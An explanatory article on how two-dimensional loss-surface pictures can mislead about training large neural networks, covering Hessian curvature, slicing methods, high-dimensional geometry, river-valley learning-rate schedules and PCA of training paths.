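# How hill-and-valley pictures mislead about the training of large neural networks

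## What a loss surface is and how it is drawn

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is a search for weights that make the network's outputs match a set of examples. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the match is. It is large when the outputs are far off and zero when they fit exactly. Every setting of the weights has a loss, which can be treated as a height above the space of all possible settings. These heights form the loss surface, or loss landscape, which *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) defines as the graph of the average error on the training examples as a function of the weights.

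Textbooks and lectures often compare training to a ball rolling over this surface's hills and valleys until it comes to rest somewhere low. Terms from this picture, such as "valley", "basin", "barrier" and "getting stuck", are common in the technical literature and also appear in arguments about whether an AI system will keep the aims its developers trained into it. The picture is almost literally true for a network with two weights, but networks in commercial use have billions of weights, and some have trillions.

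### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example comes from Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network*. The network multiplies its input by one weight, w₁, and then multiplies the result by another, w₂. Give it the input 1 and ask for the output 1. The output is w₁w₂, and the loss is

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(1 − w₁w₂)².

Parameter space has one dimension for each weight. Here it is a plane, and the loss can be drawn as a surface over it. The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, for instance at (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1). These points form two curves, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative, so the surface has two long valley floors and no isolated pits. At the origin the loss is ½ and the surface is level. A small step from there towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1) lowers the loss, and a small step towards (1, −1) raises it.

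Gradient descent is the basic method of training. The gradient, ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give how fast the loss rises as that weight rises and the others stay fixed. If θ is the list of all the weights, each step of gradient descent replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small number called the step size. In the two-weight network, this adds ηw₂(1 − w₁w₂) to w₁ and ηw₁(1 − w₁w₂) to w₂. From (1.5, 0.2) with η = 0.1, the first step leads to about (1.514, 0.305) and cuts the loss from 0.245 to 0.145.

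Lejay and colleagues show that, in the limit of very small steps, w₁² − w₂² stays constant during training, so the starting point determines the endpoint. A run from (1.5, 0.2) ends near (1.61, 0.62). A run from elsewhere generally ends at another point on the valley floor, but the trained network computes the same function. Runs that start on the line w₂ = −w₁ instead converge to the origin. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of such networks, shows that this line separates the starting points that lead to one valley from those that lead to the other. It also includes a drawing of the plateau around the origin, where the slopes are so slight that training is very slow.

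Real training differs from plain gradient descent in two ways. First, computing the exact slope takes a pass through all the training examples, which is too slow to repeat at every step, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch. The estimate is noisy, which makes the path jitter, but the noise is sometimes enough to knock the weights out of a shallow dip, as *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out. Second, most large language models train with Adam, which *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) calls the dominant method for both first training and later adjustment. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so its path does not in general follow the steepest way down. A ball rolling down a hillside is at best a model of plain gradient descent, and even then the ball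 has momentum, which plain gradient descent lacks.

### Critical points and curvature

A critical point is a point where the slope is zero in every direction, so gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves. Two textbook surfaces show the main kinds. The surface x² + y² is a bowl, and its critical point at the origin is a local minimum because no small step from it lowers the height. The surface x² − y² also has a critical point at the origin, but it rises along the x-axis and falls along the y-axis. This is called a saddle point because the surface is shaped like a riding saddle. A ball resting there would roll away after the slightest push along y.

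The slope is zero at both, so we need curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, to tell them apart. The Hessian is the square table of second derivatives of the loss, with one row and one column for each weight. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of mutually perpendicular principal directions. For x² + y² they are 2 and 2, and for x² − y² they are 2 and −2. If every eigenvalue at a critical point is positive, the point is a local minimum; if every one is negative, it is a local maximum; if some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle. The index of a critical point is the number of negative eigenvalues, or their share of the total. The bowl has index 0, and the saddle has index 1, or one half when measured as a share.

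An eigenvalue of zero doesn't determine whether the loss rises, falls or stays level in that direction, and zeros are common. At the point (1, 1) of the two-weight network, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, because the loss rises steeply across the valley and stays level along its floor. At the origin they are 1 and −1, so the origin is a saddle.

These definitions hold for any number of weights, but the Hessian of a large model is too big to write out. In October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of a model with 1 trillion of them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The Hessian of that model would have 10²⁴ entries. Some methods can find a Hessian's largest and smallest eigenvalues without writing it out, since they need only its product with one vector at a time. Studies of trained networks, mostly far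 smaller than Mistral's, keep finding a few large eigenvalues and very many close to zero, according to a review by Huang and Deng (2026), *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. The surface therefore has a few steep directions and very many that are nearly level, and in that respect the floor of the two-weight valley is a fair miniature.

### How to draw a slice

Since no one can plot a surface over a trillion dimensions, the pictures in papers and talks show slices. The recipe has three steps. Choose a point θ in parameter space, usually a trained network. Choose two directions u and v, each of them a list of numbers as long as the list of weights. Then compute

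L(θ + au + bv)

for a grid of values of a and b, and plot the result as a height over the (a, b) plane. With one direction in place of two, the slice is a curve over a line. A grid of 50 by 50 points calls for 2,500 evaluations of the loss, each of them a pass over the data.

Accurate slices through the same point of the two-weight surface can look very different, depending on their direction. The slice through the origin along (1, 1) is ½(1 − a²)², which has two valleys with a hill between them. The slice along (1, −1) is ½(1 + a²)², a single bowl with the origin at the bottom.

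For large networks there are three usual ways to choose.

Random directions are the simplest to use. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) chose directions at random and then rescaled them to match the size of the network's weights, a step they named filter normalisation, in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, the source of many of the best-known images. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) plots the loss of networks trained to solve differential equations along nine pairs of random directions. The slices show saddle points around a random starting point and look like bowls around a trained solution.

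A second choice is the line between two trained networks, θ₁ and θ₂. The plot then shows the loss at (1 − a)θ₁ + aθ₂ as a runs from 0 to 1. A rise in the loss along this line is called a loss barrier. For example, the cut along (1, 1) above joins the solutions (−1, −1) and (1, 1) and has a barrier of height ½ at the origin. Three trained networks determine a plane, and Petersen and Zech recommend such planes for showing several critical points in one picture.

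The third method is to record the weights at intervals during training and find the plane closest to all the recorded points. In the image classifiers that Li and colleagues trained, this plane captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the training path.

The picture can change completely with the choice of directions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, applied the recipe to language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using benchmark scores instead of the training loss. Along random directions, they found a flat floor, where the scores did not change, with abrupt walls at its edges. Along the worst direction they found from the same point, the slice was a cliff, and a short move wiped out every ability they tested. Further training moved one of the models in directions whose slices fell between these two, some close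 to the flat floor and others much steeper.

### Distance, angle and volume in many dimensions

Intuitions about length, angle and volume come from two- or three-dimensional spaces. Three of these intuitions fail badly in parameter space, and later arguments rely on those failures.

Two directions chosen at random in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For random vectors with n entries, the products of entries are as often negative as positive, so they mostly cancel and their sum grows only like √n, while the product of the lengths grows like n. The cosine therefore shrinks like 1/√n toward zero, which is the cosine of a right angle. Li and colleagues give its average size, ignoring the sign, as about √(2/(πn)). For the same reason,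 a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the path that training took, so a slice along random directions shows almost none of that path.

In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to its surface. Shrinking a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by 0.99 for each dimension, leaving 0.99ᵈ of the original in d dimensions. That is 97% in three dimensions but less than 0.01% in a thousand, where the thin outer shell holds the rest. *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* (Wegner, 2021) derives the same formula for the cube. A point drawn at random from all points within some distance of a trained network will therefore almost certainly lie close to the full distance away. Comparisons of volume are also very sensitive to small differences in width. Widening a region by 1% in each of a thousand dimensions increases its volume about 21,000-fold.

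Many tiny changes add up to a long step. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared length of a step is the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights, so changing each of d weights by c gives a step of length c√d. Wegner checks this for random changes by simulation. A hundred random points, each with a million coordinates of typical size 1, had an average distance from the origin of 1,000.03, and the distances hardly varied. Chen and colleagues report that for one model of about 7 billion weights, random changes of typical size 0.01 to every weight had no effect on its score on a safety test in more than 90% of directions. Such a step is more than 800 units long. Changing a single weight by 800 gives a step of the same length, but nobody would expect it to affect the model as little.

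| Dimensions | Average cosine between two random directions, sign ignored | Share of a ball's volume in the outer 1% of its radius | Length of a step that changes every weight by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3% | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 99.996% | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 0.0008 | practically 100% | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0000008 | practically 100% | 1,000 |

The figures for angles apply to directions drawn at random, but the direction in which training moves a network depends on the data and the loss. The following sections cover the dispute over hill-and-valley pictures, which is partly about how much the geometry of random directions matters for trained networks. One view is that the pictures are a fair guide to training in any number of dimensions. Another is that they mislead, because a slice leaves out nearly all the directions in which a network can move. A third is that this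 criticism is right, but that arguments from the number of dimensions also mislead, because neither the loss nor the path of training is random.

Four questions test these views. Does training get stuck in poor local minima? Do networks trained separately end in separate valleys? Is a flat minimum better than a sharp one? And does a policy, a network that chooses actions, stay near where it started when further training adjusts it to earn more reward?

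## The case for thinking in hills and valleys

Defenders of hill-and-valley pictures point out that the surface exists, whether or not anyone can draw it. Gradient descent also does go downhill. A step of size η changes the loss by about −η‖∇L‖², where ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient, and that quantity is never positive. For the first step in the two-weight example, the formula gives a fall of 0.112, and the actual fall was 0.100. The loss is certain to fall if η is smaller than 2 divided by the largest curvature along the step, however many weights the network has. With larger steps, the loss can rise from one step to the next and still fall in the long run, which researchers call the edge of stability.

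The researchers below claim only that a slice of the surface along well-chosen directions can reveal facts about training, and that a simple picture can suggest experiments worth running. None of them claims that the whole surface looks like a mountain range.

### The straight line from start to finish

In the early 2010s, many researchers expected poor local minima to make networks hard to train. In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014), Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe looked for such obstacles by plotting the loss along the straight line from the random initial weights to the trained weights. They tried seven models, including classifiers of handwritten digits, a classifier of small photographs and a language model of the period. With two exceptions, the loss fell smoothly all the way. For one digit classifier, they sampled the line at 200 points, then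 took 200 more in its first hundredth and 200 in its last hundredth, and still found no bumps. They concluded that these tasks are "relatively easy to optimize".

The two-weight network gives the same curve. On the line from (0.1, 0.1) to (1, 1), the loss starts at 0.49, is still 0.28 when both weights reach 0.5, and ends at zero. The curve is flat at first because the line starts near the saddle at the origin.

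Among the exceptions, the photograph classifier had a low, wide barrier near the start of the line. In a model that learned to generate digits as well as classify them, the line ran through a second minimum with high loss, but SGD's path stayed away from it. SGD does not follow the straight line in any of these models, and in one digit classifier a low but very steep obstacle confined it to a narrow canyon away from the line. Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that they had chosen only networks that perform well, so it remains possible that SGD does meet serious obstacles in other networks and works well only where there are none.

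Later networks behave differently. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, confirmed the smooth fall for handwritten digits. But for two deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the loss stayed near its starting value for most of the line and dropped only close to the end. For a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, the loss did not drop at any of the 100 sampled points before the endpoint. Frankle then started the line from weights slightly later in training. A barrier appeared between those weights and the final ones when the line started from about step 16 of 62,560 on CIFAR-10, and from about step 256 of 112,590 on ImageNet. The barriers disappeared only when the line started thousands of steps into training.

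One explanation Frankle offers is that the line from the very start is close to trivial, because a random network is so bad that the loss falls along almost any route from it to a good one. In *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*, Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) report a result that fits this well. When the loss fell steadily along the line from a network's own starting point to its trained weights, it also fell steadily along lines to the same weights from unrelated random starting points. The smooth curve therefore doesn't show the route that training took.

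Lucas and colleagues also counted how often the loss does not fall steadily along the line. In simple image classifiers trained with SGD, they found no bumps at learning rates (step sizes) up to 0.03, but at a rate of 1.0 the line had a bump in 71% of the networks that reached a low loss. Adam and batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training, both made bumps much more common. On CIFAR images, networks trained with Adam had bumps 3.2 times as often as those trained with SGD. The networks with bumps still trained without much trouble.

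They proved that the squared error can only decrease along the line if the curve traced by the network's outputs turns through less than 90 degrees in total and ends at the right answer. A steady fall is thus partly a sign that the outputs follow a nearly straight path. However, according to *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (2022), mathematicians can guarantee such small turning only in a theoretical regime that describes extremely wide networks.

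The shape of the line does not reliably show which networks will turn out well. In *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, Vlaar and Frankle (2021) varied the data, starting point, optimiser and architecture of image classifiers, and compared the shape of the line with accuracy on new images. Training first on ImageNet removed barriers and raised accuracy, but training on less data also smoothed the line while lowering accuracy. Of three fixed learning rates, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the middle one gave the best accuracy and was the only one whose line did not fall steadily. When they started training from the weights at the top of a barrier, the network learned faster than from an ordinary start and ended up more accurate.

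The part of the 2014 result that still holds is that, for many networks, there is a straight path from a random start to a good solution along which the loss never rises much. At the time, this was a new finding about a surface with a very large number of dimensions. Whether such a path exists doesn't determine how hard the network is to train, since networks with barriers on the path can train easily and those without can turn out worse.

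### Slices that can be compared

Li and colleagues, whose plots the previous section introduced, wanted to compare networks by looking at slices around their trained weights. Raw slices do not allow this, because networks with different weights can compute the same thing. Many networks are built from units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output the same. A change of weights that does not affect what the network computes is called a reparametrisation.

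In the two-weight network, the points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function, with a loss of zero. Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the output to 1.1 and the loss to 0.005 at the first point, but at the second it raises the output to 2 and the loss to 0.5. A picture of the loss around the second point therefore makes the same function look a hundred times as sensitive as a picture around the first does.

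Filter normalisation removes this effect by adjusting the directions of the slice. A filter is the group of weights that produces one unit's signal. After drawing a random direction d, Li and colleagues rescale the part of d that belongs to each filter until it is as long as the filter itself:

dᵢⱼ → (dᵢⱼ / ‖dᵢⱼ‖) · ‖θᵢⱼ‖,

where θᵢⱼ is the j-th filter of layer i. A given distance on the plot then stands for the same proportional change in every filter. In the two-weight network each filter is a single weight, so a step of 0.1 along a normalised direction might raise both weights by 10%. That takes (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) and (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.11). The output is 1.21 in both cases, and the two slices agree.

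Li and colleagues showed that the correction matters in practice. They trained the same image classifier with small and large batches of examples. On a raw slice, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch one narrow. When they trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, the small-batch solution looked narrow and the large-batch one wide. The small-batch network was more accurate both times. The plots had mostly shown the size of the weights, and with normalised directions the differences were much smaller.

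The best-known pictures in "Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" compare networks with and without skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers and then add it back. Without skip connections, a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 had a fairly smooth bowl around its trained weights. At 56 layers the plotted surface broke up into ridges and pits, with large regions where the downhill direction did not point towards the centre, and at 110 layers it was worse still. With skip connections the bowl remained, and its innermost contour had almost the same width and shape at 110 layers as at 20. The pictures agree with how the networks trained. The 56-layer network without skip connections needed a smaller initial learning rate, and SGD could not train a 156-layer one.

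Li and colleagues suggest that the reason is where training begins. Random starting weights usually give a loss below 2.5, and in the well-behaved networks the bowl extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so training probably begins inside it. In the deep networks without skip connections, the bowl is shallower, and training probably begins in the uneven region outside it. This is a guess based only on the loss, because the starting point does not lie on the slice.

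They also checked whether the bowls are real. The curvature of a slice along random directions is a weighted average of the curvatures of the full surface, so if the slice bends downward somewhere, the full surface must too. But a slice can bend upward everywhere even if the full surface bends downward in some directions, as long as the upward curvatures outweigh the downward ones on average. So at each point of their plots they computed the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the full Hessian and mapped the size of the smallest as a share of the largest. This share was large where the plots looked chaotic and tiny where they looked like bowls, staying below 1% over a large area for one of the networks.

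This is a good check, and few people who reproduce such images repeat it. But it rules out only strong hidden downward curvature. Suppose a surface had curvature 200 in 100 principal directions and −1 in the other 900. Almost every random slice would look like a bowl, and the ratio would seem reassuring at 0.5%, even though the surface curves downward in nine tenths of its principal directions.

### A river at the bottom of the valley

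The recent work that uses the picture most concerns learning-rate schedules, which set how the step size changes during training. A common schedule lowers the rate gradually along a cosine curve, so engineers must decide in advance how long training will last. The newer warmup-stable-decay schedule raises the rate over a short period, holds it constant for most of the run and then cuts it quickly to near zero. The loss stays higher than under the cosine schedule for most of the run, then drops sharply during the final cut, often ending lower.

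Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this with a deep, steep-walled valley that has a river descending gently along its floor. Their simplest example is L(x, y) = ½γx² − y, where x is the position across the valley, y the distance downstream, and γ the steepness of the walls. At learning rate η, each step moves the weights downstream by η. Noise from the random batches also pushes them up the walls, which adds loss roughly proportional to η. A high rate therefore moves the weights downstream quickly, but the added loss hides this progress. Cutting the rate lets the weights settle on the floor, and the progress then shows up as a lower loss.

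A small change to the two-weight network's loss produces such a valley. In *Through the River*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2025) add the term log(1 + exp(−w₁)). The curve w₁w₂ = 1, which was level, now slopes gently down towards larger w₁.

Wen and colleagues used the picture to predict more than the loss curve it was meant to explain. If the weights bounce between the walls while the rate is high, the loss should dip in the middle of a straight line between two copies saved during that phase. The loss should fall all the way along the line from a copy saved before the cut to one saved after it. They trained a language model with 124 million weights and found both patterns. They also reasoned that the weights still move downstream during the cut. Researchers had usually discarded that part of the run and resumed from the last weights before it. Resuming from the weights at the end of the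 cut instead gave a lower loss for the same amount of computation, in models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights.

Wen and colleagues trace this shape in a language model's loss to differences in how predictable words are, with uncertain predictions producing the steep walls and near-certain facts producing the gentle floor. In their toy language, each sentence gives a city and the name of someone who lives there. They prove that the total curvature of a city's part of the loss, at the best weights, equals 1 − ΣP², where each P is the share of residents with a given name. If 99% of residents are called Ken and the rest share one other name, the curvature is about 0.02. If ten names are equally common, it is 0.9.

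Language can't be the whole reason, because the valley shape seems to be more general. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) reports the same dip and steady descent in a language model with 160 million weights and in an image classifier with only 334,000. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss of a 210-million-weight language model during the final cut in learning rate and also reports support for the river valley.

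Song and colleagues used the picture to measure where training had left the weights in the valley. A short run at a small, shrinking learning rate hardly moves the weights downstream but lets them sink to the floor, so the drop in loss indicates how far up the walls they were. After ordinary training with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the short run lowered the loss sharply. After training with a "schedule-free" version, which needs no final cut in the learning rate, it lowered the loss almost not at all, so that method already kept close to the river. When they gave the method badly chosen settings, the short run again lowered the loss. Other researchers have designed optimisers around the same idea, to speed up movement along the river or damp the bouncing between the walls, and *AMUSE* (2026) lists four such projects.

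Some successful predictions, though, are not evidence for a river valley. Momentum makes each training step depend partly on earlier ones. In *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*, Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026) proved that momentum raises the largest usable learning rate in a river valley by a factor of about (1 + β)/(1 − β), where β is the weight given to the past. For β = 0.9 the factor is 19. Small language models trained with SGD and momentum followed the rule. But the factor is a classical result for a plain quadratic bowl, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, so the match is not evidence for a river valley over a bowl.

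The late drop in loss has the same weakness. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) derived it from a general bound for convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between any two of their points. The bound does not involve a river, yet its curve closely resembles the loss curve of a language model with 210 million weights. They also used the bound to choose better learning rates for real training runs. Belloni and colleagues found that the loss does behave almost like a convex function along the path of training, in that the downhill direction nearly always pointed broadly towards the final weights.

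The two accounts are less opposed than they look, because the simplest river valley, ½γx² − y, is convex. A convex function can also produce a dip between two saved copies. The experiments support steep walls and a gentler floor, but they provide much less evidence about whether the floor is a single winding channel.

The theorems of Wen and colleagues assume a river with one gentle direction and steep upward curvature in all the others. But trained networks have very many nearly level directions, so the floor of a real valley would have to be enormously wide. Wen and colleagues expect their results to extend to a river of many dimensions but leave the proof to later work. They present the river valley as a "useful conceptual picture" rather than a literal description of the surface.

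## The case that two-dimensional pictures mislead

Critics of these pictures accept that the plotted numbers are correct but object to what people infer from a slice about the directions it leaves out. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) warns that intuitions from low dimensions can lead to unreliable conclusions in higher ones. This warning is hard to apply because it doesn't identify which conclusions fail. A few theorems and some experiments on image classifiers are more specific.

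### A random slice shows the average curvature

Take a point θ* where the slope is zero, and move a short distance a from it along a direction u of length 1. The loss there is approximately

L(θ* + au) ≈ L(θ*) + ½a² · uᵀHu,

where H is the Hessian. The number uᵀHu is the curvature of the slice. Now describe u by its components u₁, …, u_N along the N principal directions, whose curvatures are κ₁, …, κ_N. The curvature of the slice becomes

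uᵀHu = κ₁u₁² + κ₂u₂² + … + κ_N u_N².

Because u has length 1, the squares add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the principal curvatures. A random direction favours no principal direction over any other. Each weight is therefore 1/N on average, and the expected curvature is

E[uᵀHu] = (κ₁ + κ₂ + … + κ_N) / N,

the plain average of all the curvatures.

*Visualizing High-Dimensional Loss Landscapes with Hessian Directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) derives the corresponding result for slices along two random directions. Its directions have a length of about √N instead of 1, so the expected curvature is the sum of the curvatures instead of the average given by the formula above, but the sign is the same. The expected curvature is equal along both axes of the plot, and the expected cross term is zero. The average picture is therefore a round bowl if the curvatures add up to more than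 zero, a round dome if they add up to less, and flat if they cancel, even when the point itself is a saddle.

How much this matters depends on how far a single random slice can stray from the average. Suppose a surface has 10,000 principal directions, 9,000 with curvature +1 and 1,000 with curvature −1. The average is 0.8. A survey, *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026), gives a formula for the variance, which for directions of length 1 becomes

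Var(uᵀHu) = 2 / (N(N + 2)) · Σ(κᵢ − κ̄)²,

where κ̄ is the average curvature. Here 9,000 curvatures lie 0.2 above the average and 1,000 lie 1.8 below it, so the sum is 9,000 × 0.04 + 1,000 × 3.24 = 3,600. The variance is about 0.000072, and the standard deviation is about 0.0085.

Nearly every random direction therefore has a curvature between 0.77 and 0.83. A curvature of zero would be 94 standard deviations from the average, and the chance of drawing a direction that curves downward is less than 1 in 10⁷⁹⁹. Adding a second random direction doesn't help, because the two curvatures of the resulting plane are typically about 0.79 and 0.81, so the picture shows an almost perfectly round bowl. A tenth of the principal directions curve downward, but random slices almost certainly won't show them.

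The slices are so uniform because the surface has so many dimensions. On a surface with only ten principal directions, nine curving up and one curving down, the average curvature is again 0.8, but about 1.5% of random directions curve downward, so someone who drew a few hundred slices would probably notice the downward curvature.

Böttcher and Wheeler checked this on artificial saddles. With 800 directions up and 200 down, a random plane had almost no chance of showing a saddle. With 1,000 up and 800 down, only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes showed one, even though 44% of the directions led down. Random planes usually showed the saddle only when the upward and downward curvatures cancelled exactly, and even then about a quarter of them missed it. This may explain why the slices in *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* showed saddles near a random starting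 point but bowls near a solution. The curvatures may nearly cancel at the start of training, with the upward ones outweighing the downward ones later.

Li and colleagues had already warned that a bowl-shaped slice shows only that upward curvature dominates on average. The slice alone would not reveal the 10,000-direction saddle, but their check on the extreme eigenvalues would, because the saddle's most negative curvature is as large in magnitude as its most positive.

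Random slices are still a good way to measure average curvature. Böttcher and Wheeler fit a parabola to the loss along each of many random lines and average the results, which estimates the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues without computing any second derivatives. The estimate is unbiased, but its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of slices, so one more correct digit takes a hundred times as many slices.

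### Slices along Hessian directions

The obvious remedy is to stop choosing directions at random. Böttcher and Wheeler plot the loss along the principal directions with the largest positive and largest negative curvature. To find these directions, they use a standard routine that computes the Hessian eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. They then subtract that eigenvalue from all the others and run the routine again to get the eigenvalue at the opposite end of the range.

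They compared the two kinds of slice on two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-56, which has 56 layers, skip connections and 855,770 weights, the random slice showed a minimum. At the same point, the slice along the directions of most positive and most negative curvature showed a saddle, with curvatures of 5,007.9 and −16.4. The slices differed in the same way for DenseNet-121, which has almost 7 million weights and many more connections between its layers. Its curvatures were 1,937.5 and −109.1.

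In DenseNet-121, moving about 0.2 along the downward direction that the random slice had missed reduced the loss on the training images to less than a tenth of its value at the centre of the plot. The random slice had shown the lowest point almost exactly at the centre. But the loss on test images was large at the new low point, so a network moved there would fit its training examples better and do worse on new images. In ResNet-56, moving in the downward direction reduced even the training loss only slightly. The random slices gave a false picture of the surface, but the networks had lost little of practical value by not going further down.

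Plots along Hessian directions can also mislead. Researchers choose two directions out of several million because their curvature is extreme. The plot can look the same whether one direction curves downward or a million do, so it can exaggerate a rare feature, just as a random slice can hide a common one. The picture also depends on which two directions the researcher picks. For the artificial saddle with 1,000 directions up and 800 down, Böttcher and Wheeler drew three accurate plots through the same point, showing a bowl, a dome and a saddle, by choosing different pairs of principal directions.

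An earlier project, *GradVis* (Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2019), ran into this problem with a real network. It plotted the training of a small CIFAR-10 classifier along the two directions with the largest eigenvalues. After one pass through the training images, the network appeared to be circling a minimum in the plot, but an estimate of the whole range of eigenvalues showed that it was still on a saddle. That estimate, which the paper plots next to the two-dimensional slice, gives a better idea of how many directions lead down. But it describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, not what happens further along any of those directions.

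The gap between typical and extreme directions also appears outside small classifiers. Chen and colleagues found a cliff in a language model at a point where the loss looked flat along random directions. In a space of 7 billion dimensions, the squared component of a random direction along any one chosen direction is on average one 7-billionth of its squared length. A single bad direction therefore has almost no effect on a random slice unless the loss rises extremely steeply along it.

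### Planes that show any picture

Researchers can find a slice of almost any shape if they search for it. In *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019) looked for planes on which the loss forms a picture chosen in advance. They reduced a black-and-white image to about 50 by 50 pixels and matched each pixel to a point on a plane in parameter space. They then trained the three lists of weights that define the plane, one for its origin and one for each axis, to lower the loss at points matched to black pixels and raise it at points matched to white ones.

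They used a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothes. They were able to make every picture of reasonable size that they tried appear in the loss surface. On Fashion-MNIST, the picture looked almost the same when they computed the loss on test images. Some patterns were harder to produce than others. Networks with batch normalisation were worse at fitting random black and white pixels than networks without it. They took this as a sign that batch normalisation makes the surface smoother.

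Skorokhodov and Burtsev concluded that the loss surface can be very curved and badly behaved. A proof from the same year suggests a less dramatic explanation. In *A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern*, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2019) used a simple construction to show that, for any dataset, the loss surface of a large enough network has a slice that matches any smooth pattern as closely as one likes, apart from a constant shift in height.

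The construction starts by setting to zero all the weights that connect the input to the first layer, so the network produces the same output for every example. The first layer still has its biases, which are weights that add a constant to each signal, and two of these, h₁ and h₂, can serve as the axes of the plane. The later layers turn h₁ and h₂ into an output. If these layers are large enough, they can approximate any continuous function of h₁ and h₂, so the last step is to train them to produce an output at each point of the plane whose loss has the required height.

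Suppose half the examples have the label 0 and half the label 1, and the loss is the squared error. If the network outputs p for every example, its loss is ½p² + ½(p − 1)², which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.5 at p = 1. The later layers can draw a picture with these two heights by outputting 0.5 at the black pixels and 1 at the white ones.

This explains why such pictures are easy to find, since drawing one is an ordinary training problem with h₁ and h₂ as the inputs. It also explains why the same pictures can appear when the loss is measured on test images. The loss of a network that ignores its input depends only on how common each label is, which is usually about the same in the training and test sets. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that, for a given network, the same planes would show the same pictures on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, because both have ten equally common classes.

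No network on such a plane is useful as a classifier, but their second theorem removes this limitation. In its construction, the input stays connected to the rest of the first layer, and the later layers are trained to make an error that depends on h₁ and h₂. With squared error, the output can be the right answer plus √T(h₁, h₂), where T is the desired height. The loss at each point is then T, and the network is nearly perfect where T is close to zero.

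These results show that a plane on which the loss has a certain shape is not evidence that the surface has that shape in general, because a large enough network has a plane for every shape. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore warn that if the training loss included a reward for well-shaped slices, a network could get the reward through a few weights that have nothing to do with how it handles its input.

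The results do not mean that ordinary slices are arbitrary. Skorokhodov and Burtsev had to train three full sets of weights for each picture, and they note that the surroundings of an ordinary minimum generally look like a pit among irregular hills. That kind of fitting is impossible when a rule fixes the directions before anyone sees the loss. The line from the start of training to its end follows such a rule, as does the line between two saved copies of a language model, on which Wen and colleagues correctly predicted a dip. Random directions also avoid this objection. In the 10,000-direction example, even a researcher who kept redrawing them in the hope of a different picture would keep getting the same bowl.

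### Smooth curves from a random walk

Researchers use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the plane closest to the weights recorded during training. The first principal component is the direction in which the recorded points vary most, and the second is the perpendicular direction in which they vary most. Plotted on this plane, the path of the weights is often a smooth, simple curve that seems to show training moving steadily towards a solution.

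A random walk also gives a smooth curve in a PCA plot. Each step goes in a new random direction, and if the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, these directions are nearly perpendicular to one another. By the Pythagorean theorem, the distance between the positions at steps s and t is then about √|t − s| step lengths, whichever directions the walk took. All walks with the same number of steps therefore have almost the same shape, apart from a rotation. Since a PCA plot depends only on the distances between the points, it comes out almost the same every time, except that it may be flipped.

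Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the curve. After t of n steps, the position along the k-th component is proportional to

(1/k) · cos(πkt/n),

and that component's share of the total variation is 6/(π²k²). Along the first component the walk traces half a cosine wave, and along the second a full one. Plotted against each other, they form a parabola. The first component accounts for about 61% of the variation and the second for about 15%. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

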